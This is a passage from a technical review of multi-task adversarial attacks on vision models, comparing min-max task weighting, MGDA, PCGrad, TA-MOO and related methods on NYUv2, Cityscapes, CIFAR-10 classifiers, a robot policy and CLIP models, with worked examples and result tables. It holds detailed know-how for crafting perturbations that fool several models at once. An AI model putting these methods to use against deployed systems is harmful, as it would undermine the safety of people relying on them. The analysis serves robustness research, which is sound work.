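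During the attack, D's weight rose to 0.45, because D was hard to fool at the start, and then fell to 0.3. The final weights, from highest to lowest, were those of C, D, A and B, the same order as the networks' accuracy under the equal-weight attack. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest reading the weights as a measure of robustness. But when they attacked each network separately with the fast gradient sign method, B kept 50.95% accuracy and A only 18.92%. The weights seem to reflect how hard each network is to fool together with the other three, rather than alone.

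The gain was smaller in most other settings. Under an L2 budget of 3, the share of images that fooled all four MNIST networks rose from 69.12% to 95.31%. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, it rose from 73.29% to 84.36%. The perceptron was the hardest CIFAR-10 network to fool under equal weights, and also the least accurate on clean images, at 55.36%.

Wang and colleagues also looked for single perturbations that work on a whole group of images, where the method's drawback is easier to see. Against the all-convolutional MNIST network, with ten images to a group, min-max weights raised the share of groups in which every image fooled the network from 2.10% to 4.30%, but lowered the share of individual images that fooled it from 65.79% to 43.54%. An attacker who gains nothing from a partly successful group would accept that trade-off, but most others wouldn't.

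The final version of the paper, *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, appeared at NeurIPS 2021. According to its project page, the method also outperformed heuristic weighting strategies.

### The objective and its weights

Guo and colleagues presented the multi-task version at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, in April 2025. For k tasks, the attacker solves

maximise over δ, minimise over w:  Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(x + δ, yᵢ) + (γ/2) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/k)²

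within the usual budget. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the set of all such weights is called the probability simplex. (Wang and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum, because their loss falls as the attack succeeds.)

If γ is zero, the minimum puts all the weight on the task with the lowest loss, so the attacker maximises the lowest loss. This makes the attack unstable, because one step can lift that loss above the next lowest, and all the weight then jumps to another task. The γ term penalises weights that are far from equal, which keeps the weight spread over several tasks.

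For fixed losses, the best weights have a closed form, which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, derive for a slightly different penalty. Completing the square turns the inner problem into

minimise  (γ/2) Σᵢ ( wᵢ − [1/k − Lᵢ/γ] )²

plus terms that don't depend on w. The solution is the point on the simplex nearest to 1/k − L/γ, i.e. the projection of that point onto the simplex. To compute it, the attacker subtracts the same number from every entry, replaces any negative results with zero, and chooses the number so that the weights add up to 1. If none of the results is negative, this simplifies to

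wᵢ = 1/k + (L̄ − Lᵢ)/γ

where L̄ is the average loss. A task whose loss is below average gets more than an equal share, and γ controls how much more. With losses of 2, 0.5 and 0.3, the weights are:

| γ | Task 1 (loss 2) | Task 2 (loss 0.5) | Task 3 (loss 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Putting the closed form back into the objective shows what the attacker maximises while every task has some weight:

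L̄ − (1/2γ) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − L̄)²

This is the average loss minus a penalty for uneven losses. A very large γ removes the penalty and leaves the summed-loss attack.

In practice, Guo and colleagues don't solve for the weights exactly. They start from equal weights and alternate between two updates. The first is a PGD step on δ with the weights fixed. The second is one gradient step on the weights with δ fixed:

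w ← Π( w − β · [ L + γ(w − 1/k) ] )

where β is a step size and Π now projects onto the simplex. The attacker needs the current losses for the next PGD step anyway, so the weight update adds almost no computation.

If the losses stayed constant and no weight reached zero, each update would close a fraction βγ of the gap between the current weights and the closed-form solution. In the MNIST attack, β was 1/50 and γ was 3, so each step would close 6% of the gap. Less than 5% of the gap would remain after 50 steps, but 29% would remain after 20, so in a short attack the weights lag well behind the losses.

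Wang and colleagues prove that the alternating updates approach a stationary point, where neither update would change anything, at a rate of 1/T after T steps. A stationary point may be far from the strongest perturbation. The proof also assumes that the losses' gradients change smoothly, which isn't strictly true of networks with ReLU units, including the four MNIST classifiers.

### Min-max without gradients

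Liu and colleagues extend the method to attackers who can query a model's scores but can't compute its gradients. The attacker moves the image a short distance s in a random direction u, measures how much the weighted loss h changes, and repeats this for q directions. The estimated gradient is

(d/q) Σⱼ [ h(x + s·uⱼ) − h(x) ] / s · uⱼ

where d is the number of pixel values. The weights need no such estimate, because their gradient depends only on the losses, which the attacker can measure.

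The error bound for this method contains a term proportional to d/q, where d is the number of values in the image and q is the number of random directions. This term doesn't shrink with more steps. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so with ten random directions d/q is about 15,000, and the bound guarantees very little.

The experimental results were more encouraging than the bound. Liu and colleagues sought one perturbation that would fool both Inception-V3 and ResNet-50 on 40 ImageNet photographs, 20 from each of two classes. With ten directions per step, the attack succeeded on around 80% of the images in each of the four combinations of class and model, only slightly worse than the version with true gradients. It did much better than averaging the losses on the hardest combination, which also received the largest weight.

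They also compared the single weight update with solving for the weights exactly at every step. The exact solution made faster progress early on, but both methods ended with almost the same losses. Lagging weights therefore matter most when the attacker can take only a few steps.

### Results on three tasks

Guo and colleagues compared min-max weights with equal weights and with fixed weights of 1/Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the task's loss on the clean image. The fixed weights resemble DGBA's, except that DGBA's change, and the paper doesn't test DGBA itself. Each cell below gives the average damage, then the worst-task damage, on the paper's bounded score.

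| Dataset and budget | Equal weights | Fixed 1/loss weights | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, L∞ 2/255 | 35.64 / 21.50 | 40.99 / 26.40 | 41.88 / 29.06 |
| NYUv2, L∞ 8/255 | 63.30 / 44.67 | 69.40 / 50.56 | 71.82 / 58.29 |
| NYUv2, L∞ 16/255 | 69.55 / 50.23 | 75.72 / 55.74 | 78.70 / 65.01 |
| NYUv2, L2 10 | 58.86 / 41.71 | 66.00 / 48.08 | 68.60 / 54.53 |
| Cityscapes, L∞ 2/255 | 46.21 / 28.60 | 41.92 / 37.03 | 45.00 / 37.12 |
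| Cityscapes, L∞ 8/255 | 81.53 / 77.30 | 73.77 / 71.23 | 82.38 / 79.33 |
| Cityscapes, L∞ 16/255 | 88.93 / 82.82 | 84.82 / 81.31 | 87.93 / 84.12 |
| Cityscapes, L2 10 | 66.86 / 61.05 | 59.87 / 58.33 | 67.19 / 61.21 |

On NYUv2, min-max came first on both measures in all six settings the paper tested. Damage to the least damaged task was 11.8 points higher on average with min-max than with equal weights, and 6.1 points higher than with fixed 1/loss weights.

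The damage to each task at 8/255 shows where the improvement came from. For comparison, the last row gives the damage from attacking each task alone, calculated from the figures in *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks*, which lists the same clean scores for its NYUv2 model.

| Attack | Segmentation | Depth | Normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 81.0% | 64.2% | 44.7% |
| Fixed 1/loss weights | 81.9% | 75.8% | 50.6% |
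| Min-max | 78.6% | 78.6% | 58.3% |
| Attack on that task alone | 78.3% | 83.1% | 65.6% |

Compared with equal weights, min-max did about two points less damage to segmentation and about 14 points more to each of the other tasks. Its damage to normals was within about seven points of what the attack on normals alone achieved, so there may not be much room left to raise the worst-task damage at this budget. That limit is only approximate, because a single-task attack can miss the strongest perturbation. The attack on segmentation alone did less damage to segmentation than equal weights did.

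**The gains on Cityscapes were much smaller.** The paper reports that min-max improved worst-task damage by 6% on average over equal weights, but its tables give an average gain of 2.8 points. Half of the total gain comes from the smallest budget, and the gain at an L2 budget of 10 is 0.16 points. Min-max also did lower average damage than equal weights in four of the six settings. At 16/255, for example, it gained 1.3 points on the worst task but lost 1.0 on the average, mostly because it did less damage to segmentation. The paper gives single scores without error ranges, so several of these differences are too small to interpret.

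Fixed 1/loss weights did less damage than equal weights to all three Cityscapes tasks at L∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 and at an L2 budget of 10. A better balance between tasks can't explain this, because no task was damaged more. If each task's loss rose with the damage measured by its metric, the equal-weight perturbation would also have scored higher on the 1/loss objective, so the search with 1/loss weights must have missed a better perturbation.

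Step size is one possible reason. As printed, the update in Guo and colleagues uses the gradient, not its sign. Weights of 1/Lᵢ don't add up to 1, so they change the length of each step as well as its direction. If the experiments followed the printed formula with one learning rate for every method, the comparison partly measures step length. The paper doesn't give the learning rates, the number of steps or the value of γ, so a reader can't check this.

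### The lowest loss and the least damage

Min-max weights depend on the size of each loss, and a low loss doesn't necessarily mean the attack has done little damage. Suppose an attack raises one task's loss from 1.5 to 1.8 and another's from 0.1 to 0.4. The second loss has quadrupled while the first has risen by only 20%, but min-max gives the second more weight because it is still lower.

This problem was less serious for Wang and colleagues because they used the same kind of loss for every classifier. The loss is based on the margin between the correct class's score and its closest rival's, which is zero when a classifier is about to make a mistake. The margins still aren't fully comparable, because multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 makes its margins ten times as large without changing its decisions.

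Segmentation, depth and surface normal losses don't share a unit. In the example with losses of 2, 0.5 and 0.3 and a γ of 5, the weights were 0.12, 0.42 and 0.46. If task 2 is depth and the attacker expresses it in a unit one tenth as large, its loss becomes 5 and the weights become 0.33, 0 and 0.67. Depth no longer affects the attack, although the image, the model and the predictions are the same.

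In the summed-loss attack, the smaller unit would give depth more influence. Under min-max, the depth gradient also grows tenfold, but its weight is zero. In this example, the weight becomes zero once the converted depth loss exceeds 3.65. The attack would return to depth only if the other losses rose far enough.

The suitable value of the penalty γ also depends on the units of the losses. Multiplying all the losses by 10 has the same effect on the weights as dividing γ by 10, so a value that works for one set of losses may be useless for another. In the four-pixel example, with losses of 1.5 and 0.1, min-max produces the balanced step only if γ is between about 1.50 and 1.83. Above that range the step matches that of the plain sum, and below it the step matches that of an attack on task 2 alone. The range is so narrow because the closed form does not depend on the gradients, and task 1's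 gradient is about 13 times as large as task 2's.

Guo and colleagues define their objective on the losses themselves and don't mention rescaling them. On NYUv2, the task with the lowest loss may have been the least damaged one only by coincidence. If the loss for normals is 1 − cos θ, a typical error of 23.41° gives a loss of about 0.08, and the 56.12° that min-max reached at 8/255 gives only about 0.44. In the same attack, the depth error rose from 40.57 to 189.52, which would be a loss of 0.41 rising to 1.90 if the loss is in metres and the published figures are in centimetres. Normals would then have had a lower loss than depth throughout, and they were also the least damaged task with equal weights.

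The Cityscapes results fit the raw-loss explanation less neatly, but they don't look like the result of weights that tracked damage either. At 8/255, equal weights damaged disparity the most, by 84.9% compared with 82.3% for segmentation. Min-max raised the damage to disparity to 87.3% and lowered the damage to segmentation to 80.5%, whereas weights that tracked damage should have moved away from disparity. The same happened at an L2 budget of 10. The shared backbone could also explain this, since an attack on one task can harm another. The published scores are therefore not enough to determine which loss was lowest, but a plot of the weights during the attack would show it.

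### Making the comparison independent of units

The simplest correction is to replace each loss with its ratio to the clean loss, Lᵢ(x + δ)/Lᵢ(x), in both the weight update and the gradient step. The units cancel, so γ has no units either. In the three-task example, suppose the clean losses were 1, 0.1 and 0.25. The ratios are 2, 5 and 1.2, so with a γ of 5 the weights are 0.42, 0 and 0.58. Task 2 now gets no weight because its loss has grown fivefold, and measuring that loss in another unit would not change the weights.

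Subtracting the clean loss, as the stealthy attack does, wouldn't be enough, because the difference still depends on the unit.

Taking the logarithm of the ratio would combine min-max with DGBA, since the gradient of each term is ∇Lᵢ/Lᵢ. If γ is zero, the same perturbation is best for both the ratio and its logarithm, because the task with the lowest ratio also has the lowest logarithm. If γ is positive, the logarithm gives less extreme weights. In the example they would be 0.36, 0.18 and 0.46, so the attack would still try to raise the loss of task 2.

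Ratios can be misleading when the original error is near zero. If an L1 error rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its ratio is 10, and min-max may give the task little or no weight although its predictions are still excellent. DGBA has nearly the opposite problem, because it starts by giving such a task a very large weight.

Another difficulty is that some tasks can't get much worse. If one loss can rise by at most 50% within the budget and the others can rise tenfold, the first task will keep the lowest ratio and most of the weight, even after the attack has done all it can to that task. A fairer measure would be the share of the possible damage:

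[ Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x) ] / [ Lᵢ(x + δᵢ) − Lᵢ(x) ]

where δᵢ is the perturbation from an attack on task i alone. Both units and added constants cancel. The attacker has to run k single-task attacks first, and a weak one would make its task look more damaged than it is.

In the four-pixel example, the lower of the two tasks' shares is 67% with the balanced step, and no other step of the same size gives a higher minimum. With γ at zero, an attacker who instead raised the lowest raw loss would get 100% on task 2 and 0% on task 1.

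## Choosing a step when task gradients disagree

DGBA, WGD and min-max attacks all set the task weights from the losses. Other methods use the gradients, including the angles between them, to search for a step that raises every loss at once. These methods come from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several goals and no agreed way to trade one against another.

### Pareto-optimal perturbations

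In *MOS-Attack*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) define a perturbation δ* as Pareto optimal for the attacker if no other δ within the budget raises at least one task's loss without lowering any other. The losses that such perturbations reach form the Pareto front.

In the four-pixel example, there are 16 ways to move every pixel up or down by the full step. The two tasks agree on pixels 2 and 3, so moving either of those the wrong way is worse for both tasks. That leaves four steps:

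| Step | Task 1 gain (of 18) | Task 2 gain (of 1.4) | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, −, +, −) | 18 | 0.2 | Yes |
| (+, −, +, +) | 12 | 1.0 | Yes |
| (−, −, +, +) | 0 | 1.4 | Yes |
| (−, −, +, −) | 6 | 0.6 | No |

Two of the three Pareto-optimal steps are identical to single-task attacks. Pareto optimality excludes any step that could be made more effective against one task without becoming less effective against another, but it doesn't require any balance between the tasks.

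A weighted sum with fixed weights can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose only three perturbations are available, with losses on two tasks of (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). All three are Pareto optimal. If the weights add up to 1, (5, 5) always scores 5 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5.5, so no choice of weights selects (5, 5), but maximising the lowest loss does.

### MGDA and the shortest combination

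The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to attacks. Writing gᵢ for the gradient of task i, the attacker solves

minimise ‖w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ‖₂²

over weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The step then follows d, the combination with those weights. Training subtracts d to lower the losses, and an attack adds it to raise them.

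The reason for wanting the shortest combination is geometric. The possible weighted averages fill a region with the gradients at its corners, and d is the point of that region nearest to zero. Moving from d towards any gᵢ can't bring it nearer, which implies

gᵢ · d ≥ ‖d‖²  for every task i

So unless d is zero, a small enough step along d raises every loss. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove the training version, in which every loss falls. If d is zero, no direction raises all the losses to first order.

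An attack rarely reaches that point because it usually reaches the limit of its perturbation budget first. Bui and colleagues found that the gradient norm settled at a large value in all their attacks, although it was much lower with MGDA than with equal weights.

For two tasks, the weight on the first is

w₁ = (‖g₂‖² − g₁·g₂) / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² − 2g₁·g₂)

with values below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer limit. Take two gradients at right angles with lengths of 10 and 1, g₁ = (10, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1). Then w₁ = 1/101, or about 0.01, and w₂ is about 0.99. The combined gradient is (0.10, 0.99), which points almost exactly along the smaller gradient.

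Both losses now rise by the same absolute amount. This is 99.5% of the largest rise that a step of that length could produce for task 2, and 10% for task 1. Adding the gradients reverses these percentages. When the gradients are at right angles, MGDA's weights are proportional to 1/‖gᵢ‖², whereas weights proportional to 1/‖gᵢ‖ would give both tasks the same percentage. MGDA therefore overcorrects for gradient dominance, and the smallest gradient has the most influence on the step.

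MGDA is also sensitive to units, but in the opposite way from the plain sum. Converting a depth loss from metres to centimetres makes its gradient 100 times as long. If that gradient is at right angles to the others, its weight falls by a factor of 10,000 relative to theirs, and depth has a hundredth of its former relative influence on the step.

### PCGrad and the opposing component

PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020 for training multi-task networks, leaves the gradients alone unless two of them conflict. If gᵢ · gⱼ is negative, it replaces gᵢ with

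gᵢ − ( gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖² ) gⱼ

This removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ. The remainder is at right angles to gⱼ, so moving along it doesn't change task j's loss to first order. PCGrad treats gⱼ the same way and then adds or averages the results. An attack uses the same formula, but the attacker moves along the result instead of against it.

The table compares the rules on the two gradients above and on a conflicting pair, g₁ = (10, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is −0.6. Each cell gives the gain for task 1 and then for task 2, each divided by the largest gain that task could get from a step of the same L2 length.

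| Rule | Gradients at right angles | Conflicting gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 99.5% / 10% | 99.6% / −53% |
| PCGrad | 99.5% / 10% | 75% / 7.5% |
| MGDA | 10% / 99.5% | 7.5% / 75% |
| Divide each gradient by its length, then add | 71% / 71% | 45% / 45% |

PCGrad stops the attack from improving task 2's predictions, but the attack still has very little effect on task 2, because PCGrad corrects the angle between the gradients and not the difference in their lengths. When the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad simply adds them, as in the four-pixel example, where the dot product is positive.

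With two tasks, PCGrad's combined step can't lower either loss to first order. With three or more, it can, because removing the part of one task's gradient that opposes a second task can restore a part that opposes a third.

### What the sign does to these guarantees

MGDA guarantees that every loss rises along d, but under an L∞ budget the attacker moves along sign(d), which the guarantee doesn't cover.

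In the four-pixel example, ‖g₂‖² is 0.54 and g₁·g₂ is 1.1, so the formula gives a negative w₁ and MGDA puts all the weight on task 2. A step along g₂ would raise both losses, but a step along its sign, (−, −, +, +), raises task 2's loss by the full 1.4α and leaves task 1's unchanged. If task 1's slope at pixel 1 were 7 instead of 6, a step along g₂ would still raise both losses, but the sign step would lower task 1's by α. This is because taking the sign makes g₂'s small entry at pixel 1 as large as the others, and task 1's loss depends heavily on that pixel.

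PCGrad's two-task guarantee fails for the same reason. Projecting the perturbation back into the budget can also break either guarantee, even under an L2 budget, because it removes part of the step.

An attacker can restore MGDA's guarantee by minimising the L1 norm of the combined gradient instead of its L2 norm. The smallest L1 norm equals the largest gain that a step within the L∞ limit can give every task at once. In the example, the best such step moves pixel 1 in task 2's direction by 77% of the full amount and moves the other pixels as before. Both losses then rise by 1.35α. The tasks are still unbalanced, because 1.35α is 97% of task 2's possible gain and 7.5% of task 1's.

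Hoang and colleagues fine-tune language models on several languages and find that conflicts between the languages' gradients concentrate in certain layers, so they apply MGDA or PCGrad separately to each block of parameters. They don't study attacks, but the approach could also be used for them. Under an L∞ budget the natural block is a single pixel value, and MGDA and PCGrad then give the same signed step. A pixel stays unchanged if any two tasks' gradients have opposite signs there. Otherwise it moves in the direction that raises every loss, so taking the sign of the step does no harm.

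Updating only the pixels where all the tasks agree leaves part of the perturbation budget unused. In the example, the step becomes (0, −, +, 0), the same result as taking each gradient's sign before adding. With three unrelated gradients, all the tasks would agree on only about a quarter of the pixels.

### Favouring the goals not yet achieved

MGDA gives weight to a short gradient whether or not the task behind it still needs attention. Bui and colleagues add that information. Their method, TA-MOO (task-oriented multi-objective optimisation), checks at every step which goals the attack has already achieved. In most of their experiments each task is a separate classifier, and the goal is to make it choose the wrong class. The weights come from

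minimise ‖Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ‖₂² + λ · Ω(w)

Ω(w) = (sum of wᵢ² over achieved goals) + (1/u) · (1 − sum of wᵢ over unachieved goals)²

where u is the number of goals not yet achieved. The weights add up to 1, so the last bracket is simply the total weight on the achieved goals. If the attack has fooled two of four classifiers and they have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the penalty is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.25/2 = 0.255. It reaches zero when the fooled classifiers have no weight at all. How to divide the weight among the others is left to MGDA.

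The method is plain MGDA when λ is zero. A very large λ makes it apply MGDA only to the unachieved goals, which risks undoing earlier successes. Bui and colleagues used λ = 100 throughout, and values above 200 weakened the attack.

In their main test, they attacked four classifiers (ResNet18, VGG16, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet) trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Each attack took 100 signed steps within an L∞ budget of 8/255 and used the cross-entropy loss. A second test used four ResNet18 networks. The table also includes CAGrad, which chooses the step that helps the worst-off task most while staying close to the average gradient.

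| Rule | All four architectures fooled | GoogLeNet fooled | EfficientNet fooled | All four ResNet18s fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.21% | 48.38% | 47.03% | 28.17% |
| PCGrad | 28.25% | 48.13% | 47.14% | 28.30% |
| CAGrad | 30.23% | 45.92% | 52.20% | 35.22% |
| MGDA | 25.16% | 37.05% | 56.11% | 32.50% |
| Min-max | 35.75% | – | – | – |
| TA-MOO | 38.01% | 49.29% | 53.40% | 41.01% |

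TA-MOO fooled all four architectures on nearly ten percentage points more images than equal weights did, and its result varied by only about 0.3 points across five random seeds. Min-max weights achieved about three quarters of that gain, so knowing which architectures are not yet fooled adds less than the comparison with equal weights suggests.

MGDA did worse than equal weights on the four architectures, which Bui and colleagues attribute to MGDA concentrating on EfficientNet. EfficientNet's gradient had an average length of 0.98, compared with 4.29 to 7.35 for the other three, and MGDA gave it an average weight of 0.53. MGDA beat equal weights on the four ResNet18s, whose gradients were similar in length.

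An exact solver would probably have been even more one-sided. For an image whose gradients have the average lengths and angles that Bui and colleagues report, the shortest combination is EfficientNet's gradient alone. Their solver takes ten small steps at a time and often stops before it puts all the weight on one task. In one demonstration, the correct weight for one task was 1, but the solver gave it 0.28.

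A high weight on EfficientNet did not by itself weaken the attack. When Bui and colleagues started from MGDA's average weights and kept them practically fixed, the attack fooled all four classifiers on 29.12% of images, slightly more than with equal weights. Updating the weights as usual from the same start gave 28.64%, so the updates alone don't explain MGDA's 25.16%. With the usual updates, starting from nearly equal weights gave 29.53%, although the default start is exactly equal. The result therefore depends on the starting weights, and the paper doesn't explain why.

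Bui and colleagues conclude that attacks suffer from domination rather than conflict. They measured the cosine between every pair of gradients and found averages from 0.34 to 0.44, so the gradients broadly agreed. This explains why PCGrad and equal weights gave almost the same result, since PCGrad changes gradients only when their dot product is negative.

Two task gradients with a positive cosine can still have opposite signs at many pixels. If their entries follow a normal distribution, a cosine of 0.4 means that the signs differ at about 37% of the pixels. PCGrad doesn't resolve these disagreements, because it only changes gradients when their cosine is negative.

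**MGDA can help when the shortest gradients belong to tasks on which the attack has not yet succeeded.** Bui and colleagues also searched for single perturbations that work on a group of images, treating each image as a task. In one group of eight, the gradient lengths ranged from about 0.00003 to 11.5, and the five shortest all belonged to images on which the attack had not yet succeeded. With groups of eight on a ResNet18, the average success rate was 30.34% with equal weights, 35.92% with MGDA and 39.31% with TA-MOO. But on EfficientNet with groups of 20, TA-MOO reached only 30.41%, compared with 33.49% for equal weights.

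TA-MOO also needs a separate gradient for each task. Attacking the four classifiers took 1,960 milliseconds per image, against 640 with equal weights.

The larger obstacle for depth or segmentation is that TA-MOO needs a test for whether a goal has been achieved, so the attacker would have to pick a success threshold by hand. A low threshold would take weight off a task that the attack could still damage badly, and an unreachable one would keep weight on the task to no effect.

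### Several losses for one task

An attacker can also have several objectives for a single prediction. Attacks on classifiers optimize a substitute for the classification error, such as cross-entropy or the margin, and no single substitute works best on every image. Guo, Gong and colleagues combine eight of these substitutes in an attack called MOS-8.

The attack optimises a small set of perturbations together. For each loss it takes the best value that any perturbation in the set achieves, and then it raises the lowest of these values. With a set of one, the smooth version of this objective is

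maximise −μ log Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ/μ)

where μ controls the smoothing. Its gradient gives loss i a weight proportional to exp(−Lᵢ/μ), so the lowest loss has the most weight, as in a min-max attack. It also has the same weakness when losses differ in scale, since one of the eight can never exceed 1 and cross-entropy has no limit.

The eight losses conflicted very little. Of the perturbations that contributed most to the objective, 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet scored high on all eight losses. Across the 12 CIFAR-10 models, a single perturbation came within 0.27 to 0.76 percentage points of the best result that 40 separate attacks could find for each image.

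Combining the losses brought little improvement over separate attacks. Across all 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, MOS-8 with five perturbations beat an attack on cross-entropy alone by 1.85 to 3.78 points. But it stayed within 0.20 points of running eight attacks, one per loss, and keeping whichever worked. The choice of losses mattered more. On one large model, three well-chosen losses with one perturbation reached 33.51%, the same as all eight losses with five perturbations, while three standard losses reached 31.19%.

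All eight losses target the same wrong label, so their agreement is weak evidence that depth and segmentation losses would agree. An attacker with one goal can also try several perturbations and keep the best, whereas a joint attack must make every task fail on the same image.

### Evidence of conflict in a robot policy

*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) found conflicting gradients when attacking a robot policy that turns camera images into movements. The policy starts from random noise and refines it into a series of actions in ten steps. At each step, the attack's loss measures how far the perturbation shifts the policy's output, and the attacker can add these losses over several steps.

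Gradients from neighbouring steps pointed in similar directions, but the cosine between the first and last was about −0.35. Tae and Lee measure the cancellation by dividing the length of the summed gradient by the sum of the individual lengths. A ratio of 1 means all the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they cancel completely. The table shows how PCGrad changed this ratio and the attack's success rate, which is the share of normally successful robot tasks that failed. The last column is a calculated reference point.

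| Steps in the sum | Ratio, plain sum → PCGrad | Success, plain sum → PCGrad | Ratio for unrelated gradients of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 92% → 100% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.88 → 0.97 | 77% → 100% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.45 → 0.74 | 14.9% → 30.9% | 0.32 |

PCGrad clearly helped here, unlike in the attack on four classifiers. Some dot products between task gradients must have been negative during the optimisation, because PCGrad changes gradients only in that case.

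However, cancellation is less convincing as an explanation for the whole drop in success. With five steps, the summed gradient kept 88% of its possible length, and length makes no difference to the signed steps the attack used, so the harm must have come from pixels where the gradient's sign changed. Even with ten steps, the sum kept 45% of its possible length, which is more than ten unrelated gradients of equal length would keep.

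The last few steps may also have been poor targets. Attacks on any one of them alone achieved almost nothing, while an attack on the first step alone succeeded 99.8% of the time. PCGrad recovered only 16 of the 85 points lost by adding the other nine steps. If the late steps had longer gradients, they could have dominated the sum, and PCGrad doesn't correct for differences in length. Tae and Lee don't report gradient lengths, so their results can't separate the two causes.

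The exact success rates are also uncertain. The plain sum reached 77.5% with three steps and 79.7% with five in the main results, but 92% and 77% in the PCGrad test, and scores varied widely between random seeds.

### Can projection reconcile very different models?

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, argue that projection can't reconcile the task gradients when the targets are different enough. They perturb photographs of faces so that image-editing models fail on them. One target is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and another is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They argue that the pixel gradients of the two kinds of model are nearly at right angles and interfere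 destructively because the models learn so differently.

The first half of that claim doesn't imply the second. If two task gradients have equal length and are at right angles, a step along their sum gives each task 71% of its possible gain, with no cancellation. The paper's main text also gives no measured cosines, and an average dot product near zero could result from strong agreement on some images and strong conflict on others.

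PCGrad's results suggest some conflict between the task gradients. Zhang, Gao and colleagues score each attack by how similar the edited photograph is with and without the perturbation, so a lower score means a stronger attack. PCGrad lowered the similarity from 0.681 to 0.656 for the diffusion model and from 0.650 to 0.620 for the GAN. When they replaced the GAN with a VQ-VAE, a model that rebuilds images from a fixed set of learned codes, PCGrad still slightly strengthened the attack on the diffusion model (0.661 to 0.654) but weakened the attack on the VQ-VAE (0.796 to 0.818).

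The paper's own method, which compares the models' internal features instead, did much better, with 0.512 against the diffusion model and 0.523 against the GAN. But it also divides each gradient by its length before adding, expressly to stop one model from dominating. The plain sum skips this step, and the paper doesn't describe it for PCGrad, so the comparison doesn't show that projection failed because the gradients conflicted too strongly. Running PCGrad on gradients of equal length would be a fairer test.

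### Why the findings differ

The similarity of the targets is the most likely explanation. The four classifiers in the TA-MOO test had the same input image, correct label and loss. Perturbations that fool one classifier often fool others, so it isn't surprising that their gradients agree. The ten steps of the robot policy start from different amounts of noise, and their losses reward a shift in the output without specifying its direction. A perturbation can therefore push early and late outputs in conflicting directions.

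The tests also differed in that each image in the classifier test had its own perturbation, while the robot attack used one perturbation for a pool of 696 camera frames. The robot attack's gradients are therefore averages over many scenes, which may change the angles between them. The number of pixels can't explain the difference, because both perturbations covered 32 × 32 colour pixels.

Research on training also suggests that conflict depends on the model. Hoang and colleagues measured gradients for eight languages with respect to a model's parameters. The cosines between these gradients were frequently negative in Meta-Llama-3-8B, but mostly positive in Qwen3-8B-Base, with occasional sharp conflicts.

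None of these experiments measured the pixel gradients of segmentation, depth and surface normals in a shared network. The published attacks on NYUv2 provide indirect evidence that these gradients are not strongly opposed, because an ordinary attack on any one of the tasks also damages the other two. In the stealthy-attack experiments, for example, attacking normals alone more than doubled the depth error. On that model, PCGrad would therefore probably change little, and correcting for the gradients' different lengths would matter more.

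## Tasks held in separate models or reached through different prompts

When tasks share a backbone, a perturbation that disturbs the shared features can affect every head. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced DGBA, found that attacks transfer between tasks more easily when the tasks share more parameters. Separate models don't share parameters, so each has its own gradient, and a perturbation that ruins one model's predictions may barely affect another's.

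This can happen even when one model is derived from the other. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP together with DenseCLIP. CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and DenseCLIP is an object detector fine-tuned from CLIP. Both used the same backbone design. The table shows how much of its clean score each model lost at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Retrieval means picking the right text for a picture.

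| Attack | Detection (DenseCLIP) | Retrieval (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP alone | 15.8% | 99.8% |
| PGD on DenseCLIP alone | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| PGD on the sum of both losses | 100.0% | 15.7% |

The summed-loss attack behaves almost like the attack on the detector alone, as would be expected if the detector's gradient dominates the sum. Min-max attacks on several classifiers also target separate models, but those classifiers all had the same kind of loss.

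### A generator with one decoder per task

One way to avoid the compromise is to give each task its own perturbation. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack*, trained a neural network, called a generator, that turns an image into perturbations directly, so the attacker doesn't have to run PGD on every new image. It has an encoder f that all tasks share and a decoder gₜ for each task t:

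vₜ = gₜ( f(x) )

The generator then scales vₜ to fit the budget. A universal version takes a random pattern as input instead of an image and adds the same vₜ to every image.

Training maximises the equally weighted average of log Lₜ(x + vₜ) over the tasks. Like DGBA's objective, this is a sum of logarithms, and Guo, Xu and colleagues chose the logarithm for a similar reason, to stop tasks with large losses from dominating. However, each task's loss depends only on that task's own perturbation, so the tasks constrain each other only through the encoder they share. In the four-pixel example, task 1 could therefore gain its full 18 and task 2 its full 1.4, each on a different copy of the image.

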